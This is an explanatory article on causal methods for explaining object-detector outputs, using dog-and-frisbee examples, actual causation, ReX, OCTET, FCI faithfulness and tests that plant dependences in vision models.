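Each score in this example matches exactly one value of u. If the analyst had recorded only that the detector found the frisbee, they could infer in the first step only that u was at least 0.15. Without the dog, a detection requires a u of at least 0.40. If u is at least 0.15 in 30% of pictures and at least 0.40 in 6%, the detector would still have found 20% (6/30) of these frisbees without the dog.

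*Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) sets out the general conditions. Abduction gives a single value for each noise term when each equation is one-to-one in its noise term. The data then determine the counterfactual if the variables share no unmeasured causes and each equation's output always rises or always falls as its noise term grows.

### What stays uncertain with a real detector

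The analyst can run a real detector again on a picture of the scene without the dog, so there is no need to estimate the equation for its score. However, it is uncertain what that picture should look like.

Editing the original photograph does much of the work of abduction, because every pixel the editor leaves alone keeps its light and blur. But the photograph contains no record of what was behind the dog. The analyst can have an inpainting model fill the gap in ten different ways and run the detector on each version. If the scores range from 0.24 to 0.41, the detector misses the frisbee whatever was behind the dog. If they range from 0.44 to 0.57, the photograph can't settle the question. (Editing artefacts add to this uncertainty, as the last section explained.)

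The analyst must also decide what else would change if the dog were absent. It is more useful to remove only the dog and its physical effects on the picture, such as its shadow, than to change people's decisions as well. The frisbee therefore stays in the picture. Its owner might not have thrown it without the dog, but that explains nothing about the detector.

### Generating the altered scene

Some researchers train a causal model to produce the altered picture. Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, used neural networks as the equations of a structural causal model. For simple variables, they used normalising flows, which are networks that turn noise into a value and can be run backwards to recover the noise. Images have too many pixels for this to be practical, so they trained one network to estimate an image's noise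 terms and another to rebuild the image from them.

To remove a dog from the park photograph, such a model would infer the photograph's noise terms, set dog to 0, recompute every variable that depends on the dog, and generate a new image. The analyst would then run the detector on the new image.

Pawlowski and colleagues tested their models on brain scans and on synthetic images based on handwritten digits. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) trained a separate model for each variable and compared several types of image generator for the last step. None of this work explains a detector, and street or park scenes would be much harder. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) notes that the method needs a fully specified causal model with no unmeasured confounders. Another survey, *Causal Machine Learning* (2022),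 reports that researchers had applied the method to graphs of five variables and that larger graphs were an open problem.

These models also regenerate the whole image, including the frisbee, so the analyst should regenerate the picture both with and without the dog and compare the two versions.

### The smallest edit that changes the output

Research on explainable AI usually uses "counterfactual explanation" in a different sense, to mean the smallest meaningful change to an input that changes a model's output. To avoid confusion, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) call this a contrastive explanation in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*.

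With a structural causal model, the analyst chooses a change, such as removing the dog, and works out the result. A search for the smallest edit starts instead from a result the analyst has chosen, such as a missed frisbee, and software looks for a change that produces it. The frisbee above scored 0.55, so an edit only has to lower the score by slightly more than 0.05. The search might do this by making the rim a little duller, without changing the dog.

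An edit might also shrink only the frisbee. This would show how the detector responds to the edited picture, but not what would have happened if the photographer had stood farther back, because the dog would then have looked smaller too.

*OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) searches for small edits to street scenes to explain driving decisions rather than detections. The model in its main experiments is a classifier that predicts from a car's camera image whether the car can move forward, stop, turn left or turn right.

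1. A generative network represents the scene as 40 "blobs". Each has a position, size, proportions and angle, and a list of numbers for its appearance. The network learned this from driving pictures without any labels, and some blobs came to represent particular things, such as the car ahead.
2. A second network estimates the blobs for the photograph. An optimiser then adjusts them until the generated picture resembles the original, both in its pixels and in the classifier's internal activity.
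3. The optimiser changes the blobs again to bring about the opposite decision. It minimises this quantity, where λ controls how strongly it avoids large changes:

```
error in reaching the target decision
  + λ · (total change in the blobs' positions and appearance)
```

The total is a sum of absolute changes, which favours altering a few blobs and leaving the rest unchanged. A user can also restrict the search to particular blobs. In one scene, the classifier did not choose "stop" although the car ahead seemed to be braking. Restricting the search to that car showed that the decision would have been "stop" if the car had been closer and its brake lights clearer. When Zemni and colleagues restricted the search to unused car blobs, the search added another vehicle with its brake lights on, which also changed the decision to "stop". They had not expected this and suggest it may deserve investigation.

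The method lets every blob change independently, so its results are smallest edits, not counterfactuals from a causal graph. Step 2 can also change the decision before the search begins. According to Zemni and colleagues' supplement, the reconstructed picture gave the same decision as the original in 91.3% of cases. This step also caused most of the unnecessary differences between the original and final pictures.

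Forty volunteers familiar with deep learning took part in a user study. The researchers had trained a deliberately flawed classifier, whose decision about turning right could depend on cars on the left. Everyone saw 16 pictures with the classifier's decisions, and half the participants also saw OCTET's altered version of each picture. All 40 then predicted the classifier's decisions on 12 new pictures, without explanations. The classifier was wrong on half of these new pictures, so participants could not succeed just by judging the road themselves.

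The group that had seen OCTET's pictures predicted 70% of the decisions correctly, compared with 52.5% for the other group (p = 0.0028). Thirteen of the 20 people in the OCTET group mentioned the left side when describing the classifier's behaviour, and nobody in the other group did. The study shows that the altered pictures were better than no explanation, but it did not compare them with heat maps or with simple edits such as erasing one car at a time.

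An analyst could adapt OCTET to a detector by setting a low frisbee score as the target. The frisbee's position would have to stay fixed, because otherwise the search could move the frisbee out of the box where the analyst measures the score.

*Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* (2026) uses a diffusion model to edit objects or parts of objects. The researchers tested the method on rendered scenes of textured shapes and on portraits. Participants in their user study preferred its subtler edits, but this does not show that they understood the model being explained any better.

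### When either cause would have been enough

Suppose another detector gives a frisbee a score of 0.30 by itself, and that a dog and a park background each add 0.25. (These numbers are invented too.)

| | Park | Beach |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| No dog | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The original photograph shows a dog and a frisbee in a park, and the detection threshold is 0.5. Under the simplest test of causation, the "but for" test, the dog caused the frisbee's detection only if the detector would have missed the frisbee without the dog. The frisbee still scores 0.55 without the dog, and the detector also finds it without the park. By this test, neither the dog nor the park caused the detection, yet the detector misses the frisbee when both are removed.

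The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a theory of actual causation that handles such cases. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, use a simplified version of it. In this version, a set of variables is an actual cause of an outcome under three conditions:

1. The variables had the values in question, and the outcome occurred.
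2. Changing the variables in the set, and no others, could have prevented the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the set would have been enough to prevent it.

The dog and the park together meet all three conditions, so the pair is the cause and each is part of it. Halpern and Pearl's original definition counted the dog as a cause by itself, because the dog affects the output once the park is removed.

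Hana Chockler and Halpern added a measure of how much each variable contributed. A variable's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest actual cause that contains it, or 0 if no actual cause contains it. The dog and the park each have a responsibility of 1/2. If five things were present and any one of them would have been enough for a detection, each would have a responsibility of 1/5.

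The puzzle arises only because the threshold turns the score into a yes-or-no detection. Removing either the dog or the park lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.55, so an analyst who records scores as well as detections will see that both contributed.

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) can make a reported box fail the "but for" test. Suppose two boxes fit the frisbee, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and NMS deletes the second. Without the first box, the second would have survived, and the detector would still have reported a frisbee. The full theory deals with this by letting the analyst hold other variables at their actual values. If the second box stays deleted, removing the first leaves no detection, so the first box is an actual cause. The second is not, because removing it makes no difference while the first box is there.

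### Responsibility for regions of a detection

ReX, a tool for explaining image classifiers, applies the idea of responsibility to regions of an image. *You Only Explain Once* (Kelly, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) adapts ReX to object detectors. Each region is a variable with two values, visible or masked.

1. Run the detector and record every box and its label.
2. Divide each box at random into several parts, for example four.
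3. Make test images in which everything is masked except one part of each box. One test image might show the upper left part of every box, another the upper right part of every box. A single run of the detector therefore tests all the objects at once. If no single part is enough for the detector to give an object its original label, try pairs of parts, and so on.
4. As soon as one part or combination is enough, discard the rest of that box and divide what remains into smaller parts. This is the pruning that saves most of the work. Stop when no smaller region is enough.
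5. Give each pixel a responsibility of 1 divided by the number of parts in the combination that was enough. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new random divisions and add up the results.
6. For each box, start with a fully masked image and reveal the box's pixels in order of responsibility until the detector gives the original label again. The visible pixels are the explanation.

Kelly and colleagues compared this with the original ReX, which they ran separately on each object. The table shows the average number of times each version ran the detector.

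| Detector | Objects in the image | One at a time | All together | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | 10 | 2,071 | 271 | 7.6 |
| YOLO | 20 | 3,864 | 321 | 12.0 |
| SSD | 10 | 2,069 | 483 | 4.3 |
| SSD | 13 | 2,338 | 522 | 4.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 10 | 530 | 170 | 3.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 20 | 4,358 | 751 | 5.8 |

The paper claims a speed-up of at least ten times, but only YOLO with 20 objects reached this. It also describes the new version of ReX as the first such tool that needs no access to a detector's internals, although D-RISE appeared three years earlier. The new version still needs much less computation than D-RISE, which uses 5,000 masks. However, D-RISE's computation need not grow much with the number of objects either, because it can use the same masks for all of them.

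Pruning also makes the explanations larger, by 21% for YOLO, 22% for SSD and 53% for Faster R-CNN, although part of the increase is because detectors recognise small fragments less well than classifiers do. It can also produce odd explanations, such as a foot for one person whose whole body was visible. The foot was enough for the label "person", but the face might have been too, and the method returns only the first answer it finds.

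The explanations can be more useful when the detector makes a mistake. YOLO labelled a fish as a person with a confidence of 0.27, and the explanation was the upper part of the fish. The researchers suggest that YOLO mistook this part for red hair. They could have tested this by changing that part's colour and running the detector again.

ReX uses the word "responsibility" differently from Chockler and Halpern's definition. It looks for the smallest set that is enough to produce the output, whereas their definition looks for the smallest set whose change would prevent it. If ReX's rule applied to the dog and the park, the two measures would rank the cases in opposite orders:

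| What the detector needs | Responsibility of each in ReX | Responsibility of each in actual causation |
|---|---|---|
| Either the dog or the park | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both the dog and the park | 1/2 | 1 |

In practice, ReX could never include the dog in an explanation, because it searches only inside the frisbee's box. Kelly and colleagues assume that the box contains everything the detector needs. This is not always true. Faster R-CNN, for example, did much worse on bottles when given only the contents of the true box. If a detector needs the dog to recognise the frisbee, revealing the whole box will not restore the label, and step 6 will fail.

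In the graph behind ReX, every region has an arrow to the output, and no region has an arrow to another. This is correct for masks, because software can hide one region without affecting the rest. The analyst therefore doesn't need to learn the graph from data or worry about confounders. But a region has no name, and its only values are visible and masked. A scene graph learned with FCI can include variables that masks cannot set, such as distance, and edges between them, but the analyst has to trust the independence tests that produced those edges.

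### Reproducing a failure and preventing it

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) applies both ideas to crashes of simulated cars. Its graph has the same shape as ReX's, with obstacles on a track in place of regions. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that causes the same crash without the others. A necessary explanation is a minimal set whose removal from the full scene prevents that crash.

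Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were sufficient to cause one crash, and so were obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 did not prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 remained. Removing both obstacles 1 and 3 prevented it, although those two could not have caused it by themselves.

An engineer needs a sufficient set to reproduce a failure, such as a detector's false positive, and a necessary set to prevent it. Suppose a detector reports a dog's white ear as a frisbee, and either a thrower's raised arm or the park background is enough to cause the error. Keeping the arm and varying the rest of the picture will produce more examples of the error. Preventing it in this picture requires removing both the arm and the park.

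To find a necessary set, Yaacov and colleagues first estimate each obstacle's responsibility from the results of 50 random changes to the obstacles. They then remove obstacles in order of responsibility until the crash no longer happens, and search the removed obstacles for a smaller set whose removal still prevents it. In scenes with 15 to 19 obstacles, their method needed fewer simulation runs in every setting than testing every set in order of size, but the saving varied widely. The number of runs fell from 447 to 97 on one track and from 340 to 324 on another.

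They also used the necessary sets to find similar scenes without the crash. In LiteRacer, the simpler of their two simulators, their method and random changes both always succeeded, but their method produced scenes closer to the originals. On one track with 19 obstacles, the average distance from the original was 0.48, compared with 1.07 for random changes and 0.74 for DeCaF, an earlier method. In the more realistic simulator, MetaDrive, their method also had the highest success rate.

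Removing an obstacle is a crude intervention. In *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, Yaacov and colleagues move obstacles instead, and define responsibility as 1/(1 + d), where d is the smallest change in position that prevents the crash. In one scene, removing any one of five obstacles prevented the crash, so all five had an ordinary responsibility of 1. The new measure gave them values from 0.36 to 0.90, and the three highest belonged to the three obstacles that were sufficient for the crash. An analyst could measure a dog's influence on the detection of a frisbee in the same way, by how far the dog has to move before the detection disappears.

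Both studies tested neural networks that steer cars, not object detectors. The simulator could also remove one obstacle without affecting the others, which is not always possible with objects in a photograph.

### The probability that a change is enough

Necessity and sufficiency can also be probabilities. The probability of sufficiency applies to cases where neither the cause nor the outcome occurred, and gives the chance that adding the cause would have produced the outcome:

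P(detected if dog were 1 | dog = 0, not detected)

In the first example of this section, the detector misses a distant frisbee without a dog whenever u is below 0.40, which is the case in 94% of pictures. With a dog, it detects the frisbee if u is at least 0.15. In 24% of pictures, u lies between these two values. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding a dog would make the detector find a distant frisbee it missed without one, which is 24/94, or 26%. The probability of necessity is the chance that the detector would have missed a distant frisbee it found with a dog if the dog had been absent. Here it is 80%.

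Bjøru and colleagues based their explanations on the probability of sufficiency. Their framework combines a causal graph over named concepts, a generator that edits an image to match a new set of concepts, and the model being explained. They tested it on two classifiers of celebrity portraits, one for whether a person looks young and one for whether they look attractive.

Among people classified as young who did not have grey hair, changing the hair to grey was enough to change the classification to "old" in 31.8% of cases (58.0% for men and 18.1% for women). Adding glasses was enough in only 0.2% of cases. The generator was worse at grey hair than at other changes, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have contributed to the result in their example pictures.

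They also measured how much the arrows between concepts matter. In their graph, age affects both grey hair and glasses. When they made one woman's face older but left her hair and glasses unchanged, the classifier still judged her to be young. When they added grey hair, glasses or both, it judged her to be old. The probability that ageing changes the answer is therefore 0 if the concepts are independent. It is 0.121 with the arrows in the graph, because some people would also have gone grey or started wearing glasses. The probability that make-up changes whether the other classifier judges young women attractive was 0.353 with independent concepts and 0.410 with the graph. But across everyone the first classifier judged to be young, the arrows made little difference to the effect of ageing (0.966 and 0.972).

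These figures depend on the accuracy of the graphs. A language model chose the direction of many arrows, and the researchers required some pairs of concepts to be independent. They stress that this kind of model needs expert knowledge and that no automatic check can confirm its equations. Where they were unsure of the equations, they calculated the range of answers consistent with the graph and the data. For make-up, the range was 0.401 to 0.442, which excludes the answer calculated by treating the concepts as independent.

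The arrows can matter even more for a detector. In the last section, a frisbee scored 0.58 with a dog's head covering 30% of it. If the analyst treats the dog and the hidden area as independent, removing the dog leaves the same part of the frisbee hidden. This matches the case where a bag replaced the dog, and the score falls to 0.49. If the graph has an arrow from the dog to the hidden area, removing the dog also uncovers the frisbee, and the score rises to 0.66. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses the frisbee in the first case and finds it in the second.

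## Testing whether a causal explanation is valid

Suppose FCI, run on a table of park photographs, reports dog → score. The natural reading is that adding a dog to a picture, or taking one out, would change the frisbee's score. That follows if six premises hold:

1. The columns mean what their names suggest, so "dog" records whether the picture shows a dog.
2. The Markov condition holds. Among pictures that share the same values of a variable's direct causes, the variable is independent of everything it does not affect.
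3. The faithfulness condition holds, so no effects cancel out and hide an arrow.
4. Nobody selected the pictures in a way that depends on the variables in the table.
5. The independence tests gave the right answers.
6. The engineer applies the result to the same kinds of picture.

Sani and colleagues assume the Markov and faithfulness conditions, and the guarantee they cite for FCI holds only in the limit of unlimited data.

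### Doubts about the premises

Even a correctly named column can mislead. If the detector responds to patches of brown fur rather than to dogs, the table looks much the same, because the two nearly always appear together. The arrow would correctly predict the effect of erasing a dog but not the effect of replacing it with a brown bag, so the engineer can check which one the detector responds to by making that replacement.

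Under the Markov condition, two variables are associated only if one affects the other or something else affects both. Image variables can violate this condition because they share pixels. For example, "dog present" and "brown area" are associated because the brown area is part of the dog, which is not a causal relationship. Sani and colleagues also treat everything the named variables leave out as independent noise, but for a detector this is the rest of the image. The remedy is to keep only variables that an image editor could change separately. Unrecorded common causes are less of a problem because the FCI algorithm allows for them.

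Selection is hard to detect from the data alone. A researcher who had only the X-ray data, and didn't know that the controls were patients without findings, might never suspect it. The general form of FCI allows for selection, but an arrow from dog to score then means only that the dog affects either the score or a picture's chance of entering the dataset. It is better to collect pictures without regard to what they show.

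The independence tests are a weak point because there are so many of them. The bird experiment had 27 variables, which form 351 pairs, and testing each pair with up to four other variables held fixed allows about 5.4 million tests. FCI skips most of these because it stops testing a pair once it finds an independence. But one false finding of independence can permanently delete a true line, and later steps use the deletions to place arrowheads. A test may also miss an association because there is too little data. Repeating the procedure on resampled data shows how much these errors affect the graph.

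Finally, a detector in use will process pictures unlike those in the table. The equation for the score stays the same while the mix of pictures changes, as when the detector was moved from the park to the beach. The existence of an arrow therefore carries over to new pictures better than its size does.

### When two effects cancel

The faithfulness condition can fail in an ordinary way. Suppose a dog adds 0.10 to a frisbee's score as context, but half the time it also covers part of the frisbee, which costs 0.20. Without a dog, nothing covers the frisbee. The dog's average effect is:

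0.10 + 0.5 × (−0.20) = 0

The table has columns for the dog, for whether anything covers the frisbee, and for the score. FCI goes wrong as follows, assuming its test compares average scores:

1. It compares pictures with and without dogs, finds no difference in the score, and deletes the line between dog and score.
2. The lines from "covered" to the dog and to the score remain. The test that separated the dog from the score did not hold "covered" fixed, so FCI treats "covered" as a collider and puts arrowheads at it.
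3. The rule that the score causes no feature adds an arrowhead at the score, which gives covered ↔ score.

The graph now implies that neither the dog nor covering the frisbee affects the score, but both do.

A more sensitive test might detect that dogs spread the scores out, since half of the scores rise by 0.10 and half fall by 0.10. But if the outcome is only whether the detector found the frisbee, and the 0.10 changes are in the detection rate, there is no spread to detect. Editing dogs into the pictures would not reveal the error either, unless the analyst separated dogs in front of the frisbee from dogs beside it, as in the earlier edits.

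The usual defence of the condition is that exact cancellation is extremely unlikely. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) explains that, in the standard statistical models, the combinations of effect sizes that cancel exactly have a total probability of zero under any smooth distribution. With limited data, however, a near-cancellation can cause the same problem. If the dog covers the frisbee 40% of the time, the dog's average effect on the score is 0.02. With 1,000 photographs, half of them with dogs, and a standard deviation of 0.15 in the scores, a test at the 5% level would detect this effect only slightly more than half the time.

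In *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) measured how common near-violations of faithfulness are. They generated random graphs of ten variables with two neighbours each on average, and drew the strength of every arrow uniformly at random between −1 and 1. They checked whether each graph had any association that should exist but was weaker than a cut-off. Nearly all the graphs did at a cut-off of 0.1, about 90% at 0.01, and about 70% at 0.001. An analyst needs about 38,000 rows of data for even a 50% chance of telling a correlation of 0.01 from zero.

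These figures may overstate how often FCI and PC fail on one arrow of interest, because a single weak link anywhere in the graph counts as a failure. Some of those links are weak only because the arrow itself is weak, and missing a tiny effect does little harm. When Uhler and colleagues excluded weak arrows, the problem shrank in sparse graphs but hardly changed in dense ones, where effects along the many paths between two variables can offset one another.

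Training could also make cancellation less of a coincidence than the defence assumes, because it rewards a detector for finding frisbees that dogs partly cover. The detector can do this by using the dog as evidence for a frisbee, which offsets the evidence lost from the covered part.

Uhler and colleagues point out that the difficulty disappears when the analyst knows the causal order of the variables, because each possible arrow then needs only one test, with the other earlier variables held fixed. A detector's score always comes last, so the analyst can compare scores with and without a dog among uncovered frisbees only, and will find the 0.10. This works if the table includes the common causes. If something unrecorded affects both the covering and the score, holding "covered" fixed can create a false association.

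### Checks that need no new pictures

The bootstrap counts that Sani and colleagues used show how much a graph depends on which pictures happened to be in the dataset. They cannot reveal an error that affects the whole dataset, such as the cancelled dog or the choice of X-ray controls, because the error recurs in most of the bootstrap samples.

The counts also need a baseline. When two groups have the same true mean, a test at the 5% level finds a difference in about 17% of bootstrap samples on average, because each sample keeps the chance differences in the original data and resampling adds more. An analyst can measure the baseline by adding a column of random coin flips and counting how often the graph has an edge from that column to the score.

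A column of coin flips is an easy test, because the flips are unrelated to anything else. A harder test is a column recording whether another dog stood just outside the frame. This will be associated with dogs in the picture, because both depend on whether the photo was taken in a park, but the dog outside the frame cannot change the pixels except by casting a shadow into the picture. If the graph has a definite arrow from this column to the detector's score, something has gone wrong.

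Another check is to change the detector and see whether the explanation changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether heat maps for image classifiers change when the network or its training data change. Some methods produced maps that depended on neither, like the output of a program that traces edges. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test on Faster R-CNN, SSD and EfficientDet-D0. The result depended more on the detector than on the heat-map method. EfficientDet-D0 passed with few problems with every method tested, and sensitivity also varied between object classes.

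*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of task confounds the test, and that some of the failures in the 2018 experiments may reflect the tasks more than the methods. For example, if every picture shows one object on a blank background, good maps for two very different networks may both highlight the object.

The same idea works for a causal graph. The analyst keeps the photographs, replaces the scores with those of a detector with random weights, and runs FCI again. The edges among distance, dog and size should stay the same, because they describe the photographs, but the edges into the score should change. If the edges into the score stay the same, they probably didn't describe what the detector had learned.

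Comparing graphs across datasets and trained detectors takes more care, because some differences between the graphs are real. When Zlotnikov and colleagues moved objects within photographs, Faster R-CNN missed many more of them but YOLO26 did not, so correct graphs for those two detectors would differ. Graphs for the same detector should still be the same across similar sets of photographs.

### Predicting an intervention and then performing it

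The most direct test is to use the graph to predict the effect of an edit that wasn't used to build it, then make the edit and check the result. Sani and colleagues suggest validating their graphs this way but did not do so. At the time, they doubted that anyone could realistically edit an X-ray to add or remove fluid around a lung. They describe an informal test in which Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a "gun", then as a "monocular" after someone crudely recoloured the hand light beige. This suggests that skin colour affected the label, though the test used only one picture and the edit may have changed more than the colour. Google apologised and revised the system, but denied that there was evidence of systemic bias.

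*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) shows how to do the test systematically for classifiers. In three of its four datasets, the researchers controlled how each image was generated, so they could change one concept, regenerate the image and measure the concept's true effect (its ACE). They compared their estimates with this effect and with a non-causal baseline, the raw difference in output between images with and without the concept.

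A causal graph for a detector should predict the effect of removing dogs from pictures better than the raw difference in the detector's output between pictures with and without dogs. Otherwise, the graph adds nothing to that simple comparison.

The analyst should fix the graph and write down its predictions before making any edits. *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (2026) uses interventions to determine the direction of the arrows in a graph of scene variables, then freezes the whole system before testing its predictions. That graph describes the scene rather than a detector's output, but the procedure would be the same.

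*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) applies a test of this kind to a real detector, although its explanations are sentences and not graphs. Its system, SAIA, uses a language model to propose properties that a vision model might depend on. SAIA generates and edits images to test each idea, and revises its explanation when the results don't fit. To evaluate an explanation, the researchers generate ten new images that should receive high scores from the vision model if the explanation is right and ten that should receive low ones, then count how many score as expected.

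For a YOLOv8 detector trained for driving, SAIA concluded that pedestrians score higher when there is a crosswalk, and that cyclists score higher when seen from behind or at a 45-degree angle. The new images fitted both explanations, but the images with and without crosswalks show different scenes. An image generator may draw people on crosswalks larger or more fully visible, and either could raise the score. A stronger test would be to erase the crosswalk from an image and leave the rest unchanged.

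### Planting a dependence

A researcher can also build a model with a known dependence and test whether an explanation method finds it. The YOLOv3 model trained to detect fire hydrants from blue dots was an example. Li and colleagues built 130 such models, each by attaching a rule to the detector Grounding DINO. One model gave a bird its full score only if a second network judged that the background was a beach, and a reduced score otherwise.

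Over repeated rounds, SAIA's explanations became better at predicting these models' scores, and they outperformed those of three other methods. Another ten models depended on two properties. Five of them needed both, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach, and SAIA found both properties in four of the five. For the other five, either property was enough, and SAIA found both in only one. The researchers suspect that SAIA stops looking once it has found one property. The same mistake is possible in the example where either the dog or the park was enough for a detection. The planted rules are also tidier than anything a network learns from data, so finding them does not guarantee that SAIA would find a learned dependence.

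In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds to depend on a planted signal. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to all training images of one class. To confirm that a classifier relied on the signal, they added it to images that the classifier had assigned to other classes, and required more than 85% of them to switch to the class trained with the signal. They also trained normal classifiers, for which fewer than 10% switched.

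They then gave both kinds of classifier images with the tag, and compared each heat map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. On their similarity scale, 1 means identical, and values above 0.75 mean high similarity. These are the results for dog breeds:

| Heat-map method | Classifier that relied on the tag | Classifier that ignored the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
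| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag strongly when the model depended on it (first column), but almost as strongly when it made no difference (second column). The gap was wider for hand X-rays (0.65 to 0.81 compared with 0.46 to 0.61). A test that plants a dependence therefore also needs a matching model without it, since a method that always highlights the tag would pass the first half. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blur.

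The researchers also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a classifier with a planted signal, the median was 4 without an explanation and 3 with each of three kinds of explanation. The only group with a median of 2 knew that there might be such a signal and used TCAV, which measures a classifier's sensitivity to a concept that the user names. OCTET's altered pictures helped people find a planted flaw without a hint, but nobody has compared OCTET with TCAV on the same task.

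*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It reports that explanations contain a significant amount of information about a planted signal, even when the signal is not known ahead of time. Both results can be right, because a statistical measure may pick up differences between heat maps that a person would miss.

Varying the strength of the planted signal gives a finer test. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) raised the share of a sheep classifier's training images that contained a planted patch. As the classifier relied on the patch more, the attribution method gave the patch more importance. A method that responded only to how conspicuous the patch was would have given it about the same importance throughout.

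To test a causal graph in this way, an engineer could train one detector on photographs with a blue dot beside most frisbees, and another on the same photographs without dots. The engineer would then run both detectors on new photographs, adding a dot to each photograph with probability one half. FCI should connect the dot to the first detector's score but not to the second's.

### Equally good models with different explanations

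Correct explanations of two models that perform equally well may still differ. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect. *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten et al., 2025) measures it in models that predict what a car will do next, such as steer left slowly. These models take as input a description of how the objects in a scene are placed and moving relative to one another, rather than images.

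The researchers trained 100 models made of decision trees, all within 2% of one another in performance. They also trained 116 graph neural networks and kept the 32 that came within 5% of the best. For each driving scene, they used SHAP to rank about 40 features by their importance to each model, then measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, where 1 means identical rankings.

| Models | All predictions | Correct predictions |
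|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Graph neural networks | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A W of 0.07 among 32 models means the average correlation between two models' rankings was only about 0.04. The higher W for correct predictions may not show more agreement, because fewer models were right about each scene. W tends to be higher with fewer rankings, and is always 1 when only one model was right.

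Spieker and colleagues find it reassuring that the models agreed more about the most important features, scoring 0.6 to 0.9 on another measure, Fleiss' kappa. But the version they describe counts two models as agreeing about every feature that neither ranks near the top. By that formula, models that picked at random from 42 features would score about 0.91 for their top feature and 0.58 for their top five.

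They suggest two reasons for the disagreement. A scene may contain several good clues, such as a person on a crosswalk and a ball rolling into the road, and different models may use different ones. A large network may also have many internal routes to the same answer. A third possibility is that the models behave alike and SHAP divides the credit between related features differently each time.

Performing the same intervention on every model would help to tell these possibilities apart. If removing the ball changes some models' predictions and not others', the models use different clues, and each explanation may be true of its own model. If all the models respond alike, the disagreement comes from the explanations. An engineer who retrains a detector should therefore test the old graph again, even if the AP has not changed.

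A single detector can also be consistent with more than one causal graph, wherever its PAG has a circle. Editing the photographs often shows which graph is correct, whereas collecting more of them will not. For example, the edge dog o→ score could mean that the dog affects the score or that a hidden common cause affects both. Removing the dog from the pictures and checking whether the score changes tests the first possibility directly.

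### Can a few variables describe a large network?

One possible objection to explaining a detector with a causal graph is that a few named variables cannot represent what millions of parameters compute. Tiny changes to the pixels can alter a detection without changing the dog, the distance or any other variable in the graph.

A causal graph should predict what happens when someone changes one of its variables. It can do this without describing every step in between, just as a driver can predict what the brake pedal will do without a model of the brake fluid's molecules. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that when researchers corrected a few named concepts, the corrections passed along the arrows of a graph and improved the predictions of other concepts. But that model computes its answers from the named concepts, so the graph describes its real structure. With an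 ordinary detector, there is no guarantee that the graph matches how the detector computes its outputs.

Whether the graph is valid for a particular detector depends on how well it predicts the effects of edits to pictures. Suppose it implies that removing a dog lowers the frisbee's score by 0.08. The analyst removes the dog from 100 new pictures and checks whether this prediction is more accurate than predicting no change or using the raw difference in score between pictures with and without dogs. The analyst then varies what the graph ignores, such as the dog's size and pose. If every kind of dog adds between 0.06 and 0.10, one variable for "dog" is enough. If leaping dogs add 0.20 and sleeping dogs subtract 0.04, the average of 0.08 describes neither, and the analyst should split the variable in two. If no reasonable split predicts the effects of new edits better than the simpler methods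 do, the graph is not a valid explanation of that detector's outputs.
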